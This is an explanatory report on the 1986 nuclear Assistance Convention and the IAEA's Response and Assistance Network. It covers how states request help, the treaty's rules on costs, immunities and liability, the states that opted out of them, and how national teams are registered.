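# Requests for help under the nuclear Assistance Convention and the IAEA Response and Assistance Network

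## What a radiological emergency is and who handles requests for help

The Assistance Convention is a 1986 treaty whose full title is "Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency". Under it, a state facing a radiation accident may ask other states or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for experts, equipment and medical care. The IAEA is the intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, sets safety standards for them and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 2000 it has also kept a register of national teams that governments are willing to lend, now called the Response and Assistance Network (RANET).

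States adopted the Assistance Convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident, together with a treaty on warning other countries of an accident. The warning treaty took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Assistance Convention took effect on 26 February 1987. By June 2026 it had 131 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. These were 127 states and four international organisations, including the World Health Organization. Only 31 of those states run a nuclear power plant. An accident at a neighbour's reactor could still affect the other 96, but an accident within their own borders is far more likely to start in a hospital, a factory or a scrapyard.

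### Reactors and sources

A power reactor holds a large amount of radioactive material that keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and iodine and caesium can escape into the air and travel with the wind. The accident's location is known, so the difficulty is the scale of the response. Responders have to measure radioactivity in air, soil, milk and water over a wide area and decide who should leave, while specialists in that type of reactor work to bring it back under control. Even a rich state with a large nuclear industry may run short of people and instruments.

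A radioactive source is a small amount of a material such as cobalt-60, caesium-137 or iridium-192, usually sealed in a metal capsule. Hospitals use sources to treat tumours, factories to sterilise instruments, and construction crews to photograph the inside of welds. Unlike a reactor, a source cannot melt down, and an accident with one may injure only a handful of people. But nobody can see or smell the radiation, and the capsule looks like ordinary metal. A source that is lost, stolen or abandoned, and so under no one's control, is called an orphan source. Someone who pockets one may develop a burn days later and see a doctor who has no reason to suspect radiation. If someone breaks the capsule open, as happened at Goiânia in Brazil in 1987, the contents can spread through a neighbourhood. Even when no source is missing, a badly calibrated treatment machine can give patients too much radiation.

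A source that never leaves its building can also do harm. Newquay Weather's *International Nuclear and Radiological*, a copy of the IAEA's public list of events, includes a report by Czech inspectors about a worker who entered a room where a source was exposed. One faulty switch had disabled both the lock on the shielding door and the lamp that showed the source was out. The worker had turned off the room's radiation monitor and was not wearing the required personal alarm dosimeter. No one outside the plant was in danger, and nothing in the report indicates that the Czech authorities needed foreign help. Most source accidents are probably small enough for a well-equipped regulator to handle.

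The legal terms do not follow this everyday division. The *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, in an unofficial copy from the Centre for International Law (1986), defines neither "nuclear accident" nor "radiological emergency". In its operating manual for RANET, the IAEA (2018) applies "nuclear accident" not only to power stations but also to waste stores, transport, medical and industrial isotopes, and the radioactive batteries of spacecraft. It defines an emergency as a "non-routine situation or event that necessitates prompt action", and includes action against a hazard that people only perceive. A ministry that suspects a source is missing can therefore ask for help without waiting for a measurement. A country can also request help under the Assistance Convention when the radiation does not threaten another country, for example when three scrap workers are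 injured. The companion treaty on notification, by contrast, concerns releases that may cross a border.

### What a state may lack

Those three workers would need doctors who know what a large radiation dose does. It damages bone marrow first, which leads to infection and bleeding after a delay during which the patient may seem well. It also causes deep burns that can worsen for months. Few doctors see such a case. The IAEA's *Prepared to Respond* lists a nine-day course on medical response for doctors, and a separate course of four to five days on measuring dose from blood samples. Courses of that length can teach a doctor to recognise the injury and know whom to call, but they cannot replace a hospital unit that has treated it before.

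Accident victims have rarely worn a dosimeter, so laboratories estimate the dose from blood samples. The dose largely determines whether the marrow will recover by itself. In the standard method, a laboratory grows white cells from the patient's blood and counts the chromosomes that have two centromeres instead of one, a defect that becomes more common as the dose rises. Staff then compare the count with a curve made from blood they have exposed to known doses. The laboratory must have this curve, and people who can read the slides reliably, before an accident happens.

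Recovering the source safely depends mostly on keeping a distance from it. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so the dose rate at one centimetre is about 10,000 times the dose rate at one metre. A technician with long tongs and a lead container can safely recover the source in a minute, while someone who picked it up by hand could lose the hand. Finding the source may require vehicles or aircraft with sensitive detectors.

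A country might go decades without needing these capabilities, so it has good reason to borrow them rather than pay for all of them itself. Latvia, for example, has no nuclear power plant, and its research reactor has been shut since 1998, but Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews Latvia's safety framework* notes that its hospitals, laboratories and industry all use radiation sources. The help that the IAEA records from past emergencies fits such a country rather well: advice on finding lost or stolen sources, radiation surveys, recovery, reconstruction of doses, and medical care for people with a confirmed or suspected exposure. Some of the help consisted only of sharing information, as when states asked the IAEA to pass official word of a threat to one of their nuclear facilities on to other member states.

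### From a ministry to Vienna

Requests to the IAEA go to its Incident and Emergency Centre, set up in 2005. Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience* lists 29 permanent experts there and more than 200 other staff on standby for a major emergency. The centre works around the clock and, by the IAEA's figure, responds to about 40 events a year. Not all of these events are requests for help, because many states report an accident only to keep others informed.

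The main national body is the competent authority, the office a government has authorised to request help and to accept or make offers of help. This is often the nuclear regulator. Each government also gives the IAEA a contact point that is staffed day and night. The state's permanent mission in Vienna, its diplomatic office at the IAEA, may also request help.

Suppose a hospital suspects that radiation caused the burns of three scrap workers it is treating. The health ministry alerts the regulator, which is the competent authority, and the regulator fills in a form on the IAEA's secure website for emergency messages, giving the place, the time and the kind of help it wants. A manager at the Incident and Emergency Centre checks that the event is a nuclear or radiological emergency and appoints an officer to handle it. The officer looks for states with the right people or equipment and forwards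 their offers to the requesting state, which decides what to accept.

The IAEA's *International assistance* explains that the agency may first send a fact-finding team if the ministry cannot tell what it needs. Only a competent authority can use the web form, so a diplomat at the mission has to use fax or telephone. The process also depends on someone in the country being there to respond. Iran is a party to the treaty, but the IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors on 2 March, after military operations in Iran began, that the Incident and Emergency Centre had tried to reach the country's nuclear regulator and had so far received no response.

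### Four kinds of help that are easily confused

News reports often state that "the IAEA helped" a country after an accident. That can describe several quite different legal situations.

A party invokes the treaty by requesting help under it. It may ask the IAEA, another state (directly or through the IAEA), or an international organisation, even if the accident did not start on its own territory. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, and may decline. If it agrees, the treaty provides default rules on costs, immunities and liability, so that the two governments do not have to work them out during an emergency.

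States outside the treaty can also ask the IAEA for help, because the treaty provides for the IAEA to respond to a request from any of its member states. The IAEA's emergency platforms have users in 173 member states, according to an IAEA article that Energy Jobline (2026) republished, and only 127 states are parties to the treaty, so at least 46 members have not joined it. The IAEA also has arrangements for helping states that are not members. It expects the treaty's financial principles to apply in these cases, but this expectation is set out in a manual and does not bind a state as a treaty does. A team that wants protection from lawsuits in such a country has to get it some other way, for instance in the written plan that all sides sign before a mission.

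Bilateral help is arranged directly between two governments, with or without an agreement between them, and RANET does not affect these arrangements. Bilateral help may well be quicker between neighbours who already train together. However, a health ministry can ask one country for hospital beds while the regulator asks the IAEA for the same thing, so the IAEA wants each state to coordinate its requests domestically. When two parties to the Assistance Convention deal with each other directly, there may be little difference between bilateral help and invoking the Convention except the wording of the request, and the IAEA may not be involved in either.

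The IAEA can also use its "good offices", a diplomatic term that here means offering help to a state that has not asked for it. The state is free to ignore the offer. IAEA training slides chart these offers for 2005 to 2009 separately from the sending of field teams. They are right to do so, because an offer shows only that the IAEA knew of an accident and thought it might be able to help. Preparations call for the same caution, since they don't require a request either. In June 2026, for example, the IAEA (2026) had staff on standby to go to the Middle East in case of a nuclear accident.

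Counting these together would overstate how often states use the treaty. A tally of only the formal invocations made through the IAEA would be too low, because it would miss requests that governments sent directly to each other.

### Why the public record is incomplete

Even when a mission takes place, outsiders may learn little about it. The IAEA foresees up to two reports. The team leaders write the first, normally within a week of the mission's end, and it goes to the parties. The IAEA's secretariat has 60 days to produce the second, which covers the history of the accident, the response and the lessons. Only the requesting state and those that assisted it receive this second report, unless they agree otherwise. With their consent, the IAEA may share a version in confidence with other RANET members after removing private or sensitive material. A public version also needs consent. Requests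 for help go only to states that have registered the relevant capability or that the requesting state has named.

Under the Assistance Convention, the requesting and assisting states must protect any confidential information they receive through the assistance. The assisting state must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about its help.

There are decent reasons for this. The reports can describe patients' injuries or how a thief got hold of a source, and a government that fears embarrassment may ask for help late or not at all. As a result, a gap in the public record may mean either that nobody asked or that everybody agreed to keep quiet. The missions that outsiders can study in detail are probably not typical, because they will tend to be those that had already made the news or those whose governments did not mind being studied.

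The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of sources. Legal texts record what states promised each other, and the operating manual, in effect since August 2018, describes how the IAEA plans to carry out those promises, but neither shows what happened in practice. Accident reports come closest, but they are public for only a few cases. Yearly counts cover more missions in less detail, and exercises provide times for steps that accident reports often leave undated. Comparing radiological emergencies with those in other fields, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks, helps separate the difficulties caused by radiation from those any state would face when asking foreigners for urgent technical help, including in an emergency that involves an AI system.

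## What the treaty says about requests, costs, immunities and liability

The Assistance Convention has 19 articles, which cover how a state asks for help, who directs the helpers, who pays, and what happens if a helper injures someone. A state may decline any request, so the treaty is useful mostly because it sets terms for help that a state has agreed to give. A party may reject two of the most important sets of terms when it joins.

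### Requests and answers

Under Article 2, a requesting state must specify the scope and type of help it needs. Where practicable, it must also give potential helpers enough information to judge whether they can provide that help. The IAEA's 2018 manual adds the name and address of the organisation in charge of the response, a named contact for the IAEA, and a choice among eight types of help, from source recovery to decontamination. A state that cannot yet say what it needs may still ask, and it then works out the scope with the helper.

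A state that receives a request must reply promptly and give any terms, but the treaty sets no deadline in hours or days, and a state that declines need not give a reason. Article 2 requires a state only to decide whether it is "in a position to render the assistance" and to reply. Its wording does not oblige a state to help, even one that plainly could, and the IAEA's own summary of the treaty leaves the decision to each party. Under the manual, registering a team in RANET does not automatically oblige a state to lend it.

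There are sensible reasons for such a weak duty. A large reactor accident may threaten several countries at once, and a government will want its own radiation experts at home until it knows which way the wind is carrying the radioactive material. A firm duty to help would probably also have discouraged many of the states that joined. But a requesting state can't plan on any particular team arriving.

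The IAEA has a stronger obligation than states do, because it has no comparable option to decline. When a party or an IAEA member state asks for help, the agency "shall respond" by making available suitable resources allocated for this purpose, promptly passing the request to others who may have what is needed, and coordinating the international help if the requesting state wants that. The duty to provide resources covers only those the IAEA has set aside, so it depends on the agency's budget.

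A party may also ask another to treat patients or to take in people who have to leave their homes for a time. The country that receives them coordinates the help on its own territory.

If a party ignores a request, the requesting state has little recourse. Under Article 13, the two governments must first try to settle a dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. After a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A state may reject that step when it joins, and 36 parties have done so, including the United States, Russia, China, India and France. Because the procedure takes more than a year, it could not speed up the arrival of a medical team, but it might matter in a later dispute over money.

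### Direction, termination and late joiners

Article 3 gives the requesting state overall direction and control of the assistance within its territory, unless the parties agree otherwise. If the assisting party sends people, it should consult the requesting state and name someone to directly supervise the staff and equipment it provides. In a search for a lost source, for example, the national regulator would decide which district to search first, while the foreign team leader would decide who drives the detector van and how close the team goes to the source. The requesting state must also provide local facilities as far as it can and protect the team and its equipment, which still belongs to whoever brought it.

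The treaty does not settle what happens if the two sides disagree about danger. The manual partly fills this gap by barring teams from working in unsafe conditions and requiring the mission leader to find a safe alternative with the local authorities. If nobody corrects the problem, the IAEA may declare the assistance over.

Under Article 11, either the requesting state or the helper can seek to end the assistance by consulting the other and then requesting termination in writing, after which the two consult again on how to conclude it. The manual, by contrast, simply allows an assisting state to withdraw at any time. Neither text sets a minimum notice period, so a patient halfway through a series of skin grafts would depend on the goodwill of both governments, or on any terms they had written into the plan for that mission.

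A state that has signed the treaty but not ratified it can declare under Article 15 that it will apply the treaty provisionally. Several did so in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident. The Netherlands applied it provisionally, without the main liability rules, for about five years until the treaty took full effect there in 1991. Greece limited its promise to what its existing laws allowed. North Korea cited "the urgency of the question of nuclear safety" in its declaration, which the IAEA circulated. It has never ratified the treaty, so provisional application is still its only link to it.

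The article on provisional application may also help a state that needs assistance urgently but hasn't yet joined the treaty. The treaty takes effect for a new party 30 days after it joins, which is far too long for someone with damaged bone marrow to wait. A state may declare provisional application at any time before then, so a government could presumably deposit its papers and make the declaration on the same day, though getting its parliament's approval might take longer.

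### Free help and reimbursed help

Article 7 covers both free help and help that the requesting state pays for. A party deciding whether to help for free must consider the nature of the accident, where it began, the needs of developing countries, the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities, and any other relevant factors. The place of origin presumably counts in favour of a country that suffers from a neighbour's accident. None of these factors has a fixed weight, so a party could consider them all and still charge a poor country the full price.

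When the helper seeks reimbursement, the requesting state owes the cost of services that people or organisations provided on the helper's behalf, and all other expenses of the help that the state has not already paid directly. If its health ministry pays for the team's hotel, for instance, the helper cannot claim that cost. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the state must pay promptly after receiving the claim. It must also let reimbursement for non-local costs leave the country freely, which could be difficult for a government short of foreign currency.

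The helper may waive or postpone the debt, in whole or in part, at any time, and must give due consideration to developing countries when it does so. A team can therefore set out before payment is settled, but the requesting state may not know for months what the help will cost.

The treaty has no ceiling on costs, no price list and no rule for an offer that does not mention money. When the United States ratified it, it declared that reimbursement is among the terms of any help it may provide unless it explicitly says otherwise or waives payment. A government that accepts an American offer without asking about money should therefore expect a bill. Egypt, by contrast, declared that it reads Article 7 to mean that developing countries' needs must receive special attention.

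### What the IAEA pays

Under the 2018 manual, states that offer help should put any financial conditions in the offer. The IAEA may pay for the initial mobilisation and deployment of a mission, such as flights for a team, from its regular budget or other resources. If it cannot, for example because there is no time to arrange payment, the states may pay first and may be reimbursed later. None of this funding is guaranteed, and it covers only the start of a mission, so it offers little to a country facing a hospital bill for four months of treatment abroad. Payment of that bill depends on Article 7 and the generosity of the treating country.

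Each assisting state must insure the people and equipment it sends or bear any loss itself, because the IAEA assumes no liability for either. The manual does not affect any claim the assisting state has against the requesting state under the treaty. But such a claim could take years and in some countries is not available, so insurance is the safer protection.

Money has been short at the IAEA since at least November 2025, when its Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported a serious cash shortage caused by late dues, according to *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025), from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The shortage had worsened by June 2026, when Grossi opened that month's Board meeting by warning that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, as the EU recalled in the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic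 Energy Agency* (2026). More than half of the member states had not yet paid, including some with the largest bills.

Grossi also warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a repost of a September commentary. It mainly blames the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the annual budget, roughly $250 million, and have increasingly failed to pay on time. The agency kept working past August, and its members met in Vienna in September. The funding problems continued into October, when Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described limits on American money for two international non-proliferation agencies, presumably including the IAEA.

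It is unclear how much the IAEA's cash shortage would affect a country with a lost source. The IAEA (2026) still had its staff on standby for the Middle East in June, when Grossi gave his warning. A few plane tickets are a tiny expense for an organisation of this size, and it would probably still pay for them when short of cash. None of the EU statements mentions a mission that the IAEA cancelled or delayed for lack of funds.

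Slower effects are more likely. If the IAEA stops paying for deployments in advance, assisting states have to pay first and then wait for reimbursement from an agency that is still waiting for its members' contributions. A rich state can manage this, but a middle-income state with a good laboratory and a tight travel budget may decline to help, and the requesting state would never learn why. A long cash shortage could also reduce the staff who answer the phone and match requests with offers.

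### Protection for the people who come

Article 8 requires the requesting state to give foreign helpers the privileges, immunities and facilities they need to do their work. Under paragraph 2, helpers are immune from arrest, detention and criminal, civil or administrative legal process for anything they do or fail to do in carrying out that work. They also pay no taxes or duties on it, apart from those normally included in prices. Under paragraph 3, the equipment they bring in is free of tax and customs duty, and nobody may seize or requisition it.

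This protection applies only to helpers whom the requesting state has been notified of and has accepted, so a technician who joins at the airport without being on the list may not have it. It covers only acts in the performance of their duties, so it would not cover a fight in a bar. The requesting state need not extend it to its own citizens or permanent residents, even if they work for the foreign team. All helpers must respect local law and stay out of the country's domestic affairs.

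The requesting state must also make it easier for the team and its equipment to enter, stay and leave, and must ensure that the equipment is returned. If the helper asks, the requesting state must first arrange decontamination, as far as it can. Detectors and lead containers used around a broken source may well have caesium on them, and airlines will not want to carry them in that condition.

A team may have to cross other countries to reach the requesting state. Under Article 9, each party must "seek to facilitate" the passage of people and equipment if the requesting state or the helper asks. This only obliges parties to try, and politics can override it. Saudi Arabia declared that it will not be obliged to facilitate transit unless it has diplomatic relations with the states concerned. It also ruled out any involvement with Israel under the treaty, as did Syria. Israel objected to the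 Saudi declaration and to a similar one by Iraq, and said it would treat both countries the same way in return. Both sides are parties to the treaty, but a direct request between them seems out of the question.

Article 10 covers harm caused while help is being given. Suppose a team knocks over a container and contaminates a farm. The requesting state may not sue the helper. If the farmer sues, the requesting state must take over the claim and bear the cost in the helper's place. It must also compensate the helper for the death or injury of team members and for lost or damaged equipment, except consumable supplies. These duties do not apply if the individuals who caused the harm did so by wilful misconduct, but they still apply if the cause was ordinary carelessness.

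These terms are generous to helpers, and a country in trouble might resent them. Its citizens cannot sue a helper who injures them, and its government pays for the helper's mistakes. But the helper has come to another country's emergency, possibly for free, and faces risks it did not create. Without such a rule, concerns about liability may delay a ministry's decision to send help.

### Which states have opted out

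A state can reject the detailed immunities in Article 8, or the main liability rules in Article 10, in whole or in part. It must declare this when it signs or joins, and can withdraw the declaration at any time. The IAEA's list of declarations stops at the end of 1996, but the Dutch government's treaty database includes later ones. The following count for the 127 states that are parties is based on the texts in that database.

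Twenty states have rejected the detailed immunities outright, and 24 have rejected the main liability rules outright. Eighteen have rejected both, so 26 have rejected at least one.

| States | Detailed immunities and tax exemptions (Article 8) | Main liability rules (Article 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia, Canada, France, India, Iran, Ireland, Monaco, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Syria, Thailand | Rejected | Rejected |
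| Australia | Rejected | Accepted |
| Pakistan | Rejected | Accepted, except for gross negligence |
| Israel, Türkiye | Rejected in part | Rejected |
| Sri Lanka | Accepted, subject to its own laws | Rejected |
| Cambodia, Colombia, El Salvador | Accepted | Rejected |

Two entries are open to argument. Ireland made its declaration when it signed in 1986, but the IAEA's list shows none from when it ratified in 1991. Under the general law of treaties, a state normally has to confirm a reservation at ratification, so Ireland's may have lapsed. Syria, unlike the others, also reserved its position on the general duty to give helpers the immunities they need, although the treaty expressly allows opt-outs only from the detailed paragraphs.

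The table leaves out many partial objections. Fourteen states outside the group of 20 have narrowed the immunities or attached conditions to them. Norway, for instance, allows helpers to be taxed and sued in civil court, Japan reserves the right to charge income tax, and Eritrea allows lawsuits over car accidents. New Zealand rejected both the immunity from legal process and the protection of equipment from seizure. On liability, China, Italy, Austria, Finland and Denmark made the same exception for gross negligence as Pakistan. That is a smaller departure, although whether a mistake was grossly negligent can be disputed at length.

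A country that makes a declaration can also have less protection when it sends help. The United States grants immunities and liability protection to another party only as far as that party accepts the same rules. The United Kingdom takes the same approach to immunities. France has rejected both sets of rules, so neither applies between France and the United States. Under general treaty law, reservations usually apply to both sides, so a French team might also lack these protections in a country that made no declaration.

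### A patient injured in Peru

Suppose three workers in Peru have severe radiation burns and Germany sends a small medical team. One of the doctors carelessly orders the wrong dose of a drug, and a patient loses a kidney. Germany made no declaration on immunities or liability, but Peru rejected the detailed immunities, the main liability rules and compulsory dispute settlement when it joined in 1995.

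Suppose this had happened across the border in Chile, which has made no declaration. Under the treaty, as long as Chile had received notice of the doctor and accepted her, the patient could not sue her in a Chilean court and a prosecutor could not charge her. If the patient claimed against Germany, Chile would have to deal with the claim and bear the cost. The treaty does not guarantee the patient any money, which would depend on Chilean law and on what the Chilean government decided to pay.

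In Peru the patient can sue the doctor under ordinary Peruvian law. A prosecutor might open a case for negligent injury, and the police could stop the doctor from leaving while it ran. Peru would have no treaty duty to take over the lawsuit or to reimburse Germany if Germany paid. A court might also order the team's equipment seized to secure the claim. Peru's government would have good reason to avoid all this, since other countries would be reluctant to send the next team. But it might not be able to prevent it, because a government can't always control its prosecutors and should not be able to control its judges.

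The doctor could still rely on the general duty to give helpers the immunities "necessary" for their work, which binds Peru because its declaration covers only the detailed paragraphs. Her lawyer could say that no doctor can work properly under threat of arrest for an honest mistake. Peru's lawyer could reply that a state that has rejected a specific immunity cannot have accepted it again through a vaguer sentence. Italy declared that it reads the general duty as covering only the privileges listed in the detailed paragraphs, and on that reading a state that had rejected those paragraphs would owe almost nothing. The doctor's lawyer would have to win this point in a Peruvian court, and Germany could not force the question before an international court.

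She might also find protection outside the treaty, since Article 8 does not affect other agreements or customary international law. An IAEA employee on the same team could be better protected, because the agency has had its own agreement on privileges and immunities since 1959, which applies in states that have accepted it. Otherwise Germany or its insurer would probably be responsible for the patient's claim. The insurance the manual asks for covers the responders and their equipment, so Germany would do well to check before the team left that the policy also covered harm to patients.

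Flying the patient to Germany would avoid the Peruvian opt-out, but the treaty's liability rules still would not apply, because they cover only harm within the requesting state's territory or another area it controls. If the same mistake happened in a Munich hospital, even a requesting state with no declarations would not have to indemnify the hospital under Article 10. German law would decide the claim, as it would for any other patient there. Hospitals are used to such claims and insure against them, so treatment abroad may be legally simpler for the doctors than travelling to the patient.

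### Putting the treaty into British law

A state with no objections may still have to change its law before it can keep these promises. In the United Kingdom, a treaty alone does not change the law that courts apply. If a patient in Leeds sued a foreign doctor, the judge could dismiss the case under the treaty only if an act of Parliament allowed it.

The UK Parliament passed the Atomic Energy Act in May 1989. One of its seven sections deals with the Assistance Convention, and a schedule sets out the parts of Article 8 that have the force of law in the United Kingdom. The act took effect on 1 September 1989. The government ratified the treaty in February 1990, and the United Kingdom became a full party on 12 March, almost three and a half years after signing it.

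The schedule covers the immunities in Article 8 but not the liability rules in Article 10. This makes sense because immunity takes away a right that someone would otherwise have in court, and only a change in the law can do that. The government can keep a promise to bear a helper's losses just by paying.

The United Kingdom also accepted Article 8 only in part. It asked for equal treatment from the other state, and it agreed to exempt foreign personnel from tax only if their state helps for free. Even then, the exemption covers only income tax on the pay they receive from home. The amounts are probably trivial.

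### Whether the opt-outs empty the treaty

The case against the treaty is that it imposes no duty to help, so its ready-made terms are the main thing it can add, and many parties have refused some of them. Sending ministries worry most about immunity and indemnity, and 26 parties have refused one or both. The 20 that rejected the immunities include Argentina, Canada, France, India, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Spain. These eight are about a quarter of the parties that run nuclear power plants, and a reactor accident is the kind of emergency that would need the most foreign personnel on site. Because there are also partial objections and demands for equal treatment, a lawyer has to compare two declarations before saying what protection a team has.

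The numbers also support a milder view, since 101 of the 127 states have rejected neither clause outright and opting out does not seem to be spreading. Of the twelve states that joined between 2020 and 2025, only Cambodia and Myanmar refused either clause in full. Many states may have made their declarations because their laws did not allow such immunities, not because they wanted to expose foreign doctors to lawsuits. The rest of the treaty still applies to them, including the duty to answer promptly, the rules on costs, and the duty to help the team enter and leave.

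Defenders of the treaty can also point out that governments may settle the missing terms for each mission. Articles 3, 7 and 10 all contain the words "unless otherwise agreed". A government answering a request has to give its terms, which can include legal protection. All sides then sign an assistance action plan covering technical, financial and diplomatic matters. The IAEA's manual includes a sample plan. Germany could refuse to send its doctors until Peru had agreed in writing to bear any claims against them.

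This works well for some terms and badly for others. Two officials can quickly agree that the help is free, or that the requesting state will pay for lost equipment. A promise to bear the cost of lawsuits is harder because the amount is unknown and a finance ministry may want to be consulted, but a government can still make it by contract. For customs, a team can use an ATA Carnet whatever the host state has declared about Article 8. The manual describes the carnet as an international document that lets equipment into 86 countries and territories without duty or import tax if it leaves within 12 months.

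Immunity from arrest and prosecution is the hardest protection to grant. The official who signs the plan will often work for a nuclear regulator, which in most countries has no power to bind a prosecutor or to remove a patient's right to sue. If the United Kingdom needed an act of Parliament to grant such immunity, a Peruvian official's signature is unlikely to be enough, unless Peruvian law already gives someone the authority. The plan might still discourage a prosecution, and it would give Germany good grounds to complain. But the doctor would rely on the Peruvian government's influence rather than on a right she could use in court.

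The opt-outs therefore matter most when foreigners have to work with patients or in public places in a country whose law gives them no protection. They matter much less when a laboratory abroad counts chromosomes in a blood sample, because its staff don't enter the country and can't be arrested there. A country that has opted out could reduce the problem before an accident, without withdrawing its declaration, by passing a short law that allows its government to grant immunity for a particular mission.

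## How RANET registers national teams and sends them

The Assistance Convention requires its parties to tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could lend in an emergency, and on what terms. It does not set out how to keep this information current or use it to assemble and send a team. It also does not provide for regular meetings where the parties could settle such details. Their competent authorities first met in June 2001, fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

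RANET fills much of this gap with a register of what states might lend and a procedure for matching it to a request. Many of its rules make more sense given that hardly any states joined an earlier network.

### The Emergency Response Network

In September 2000 the IAEA's General Conference, the annual assembly of its member states, encouraged governments to contribute more to international emergency response. That year the IAEA set up the Emergency Response Network (ERNET), whose teams would travel quickly to an accident, in principle within their own region. Each team had to meet detailed requirements for its speciality, take part in exercises and follow IAEA safety standards when it responded.

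According to the IAEA's *Report of the First Meeting of the Competent Authorities* (2001), the competent authorities generally found the ERNET manual among the most useful documents the agency's emergency unit had recently produced, and several were studying what their countries could contribute. They favoured regional teams, but at least one participant pointed out that after a large accident the neighbouring countries would probably need their teams at home. This is less of a problem with a lost source, which usually leaves the neighbours free to help.

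Two years later there were almost no members. The IAEA's *Report of the Second Meeting* (2003) mentions applications from Slovenia, Brazil and France, covering ten teams in all, which had arrived only shortly before the meeting. Participants worried about staff, equipment, training, legal issues and oversight. Their worries were understandable, because a government that joined had to bring a team up to an outside standard and keep it there, mostly for the benefit of other countries. A government could ask for help after an accident of its own whether or not it was a member.

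The IAEA (2003) published a revised manual, dated 2002, that included criteria for accepting teams. But new demands after the attacks of September 2001 had left its emergency unit without enough staff to develop a long-term programme with the competent authorities, so Norway invited interested authorities to a meeting in Oslo in May 2002. A working group from that meeting proposed that ERNET also accept experts who advise from home. Participants at the 2003 meeting preferred to establish a basic capability first and leave remote advice for later. They asked the IAEA to bring together the states most likely to provide help, so that those states could work out how to remove the obstacles to joining.

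That technical meeting, held in March 2004, produced a completely new draft. The IAEA's *Report of the Third Meeting* (2005) explains that the new network would rely on national assistance capabilities, meaning the experts, equipment and materials that countries already had. The network came to include remote advice after all.

In its 2018 manual, the IAEA says the competent authorities accepted the draft in July 2005 as resolving the critical issues that had kept states from joining. In the more reserved wording of the report from the time, the authorities "took note" of the draft, urged the IAEA to publish it as soon as possible and encouraged parties to consider joining in 2006. They still called the network ERNET. The IAEA published the new manual in 2006 under the name Response Assistance Network, and changed the name to Response and Assistance Network in 2010.

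More than 40 countries had joined RANET by February 2023, according to the IAEA's Chinese-language news page, *新闻*. The redesign of ERNET as RANET probably helped, though its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened in those years. The redesign also weakened one guarantee, since ERNET members had to take part in exercises but RANET teams do so "when possible and appropriate".

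The IAEA revised the manual in 2010, in 2013 (after the Fukushima accident) and again in 2018. The 2018 edition still seems to be in force, since it is the one the IAEA lists in its online catalogue.

### What a state can register

The manual divides assistance into eight functional areas, which contain 46 separate capabilities. A state chooses the ones it can offer.

| Functional area | Capabilities | Examples |
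|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installation assessment and advice | 8 | Advice on reactor design, analysis of an accident, robots for places too dangerous for people |
| Source search and recovery | 5 | Searches on foot, by vehicle, by air or at sea, and recovery of the source |
| Radiation survey | 5 | Measurements over a wide area, control of the scene |
| Sampling and analysis | 6 | Soil and water samples, laboratory measurements, handling of evidence |
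| Radiological assessment and advice | 8 | Forecasts of how material will spread, protection of public health, maps |
| Decontamination | 2 | Expert advice, practical support |
| Medical support | 4 | Triage, emergency treatment, psychological support |
| Dose assessment | 8 | Chromosome counts, measurements of radioactivity inside the body |

For each capability, the manual lists tasks, expertise, equipment and expected results. A team that searches on foot, for example, needs portable detectors, an instrument that identifies the radioactive material, and people who can work safely at high dose rates. It should either locate the source or confirm that the area has none, so that the search can move to the next district.

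The state also indicates whether it is offering a field assistance team, external based support or both. A field assistance team travels to the requesting state, while external based support comes from laboratories, hospitals or offices at home. Chromosome counting works well as external based support because only the blood samples have to be sent, but someone must be on site to put a source into a lead container. For five capabilities, including surveys by vehicle, a state can also register a field team for cases of possible malicious use of radioactive material.

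States can also send equipment without a team. They can list items they might give, lend or sell, from dosimeters and generators to boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps prevent a nuclear chain reaction. The IAEA encourages states to add quantities, specifications and a means of transport. A country with a damaged reactor could then check whether a foreign pump would suit its plant before it is sent.

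### Who registers and who checks

Only a competent authority can register national capabilities. It may send an advance copy of the application straight to the Incident and Emergency Centre, but the formal application goes through the foreign ministry or the state's mission in Vienna. States that are not party to the convention may also register, and international organisations can use the same form.

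A private company cannot apply on its own. If a government wants to list a firm's robots or a private clinic's equipment, the competent authority must first certify that they are suitable, and the state must keep the certification current. The requesting state therefore deals with another government rather than an unfamiliar supplier. But the competent authority may know much more about radiation than about industrial pumps, so its certificates will be more useful for some equipment than for others.

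A registered team has to be ready to leave. Its members need valid passports, current immunisations and medical approval for field work, and they sign a statement that they are willing to go. The team should bring enough protective equipment for 72 hours, and food and water for the same period if the accident area has no working infrastructure. It also needs written procedures for calling people in, packing and shipping equipment, and working in the field. The state pays for this preparation even if no one ever requests the team.

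The IAEA reviews the documents in each application against the manual's specifications. It asks for any missing details, and if it rejects a capability, it explains why in a letter. The manual does not require a team to pass a practical test before it enters the register.

At least once every two years, states must update their entries, and the IAEA asks them to confirm that the resources are still available. States should report major changes sooner. A small laboratory can suddenly lose its only experienced chromosome specialist, and its entry can then be wrong for some time if nobody updates it.

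In a RANET review, an IAEA team examines a registered capability more closely by watching an exercise or a real mission, or by making a special visit. The team may include experts from other registered states. If the team finds that the capability is not good enough for international work, the IAEA removes it from the register until the state has fixed the problems at its own expense.

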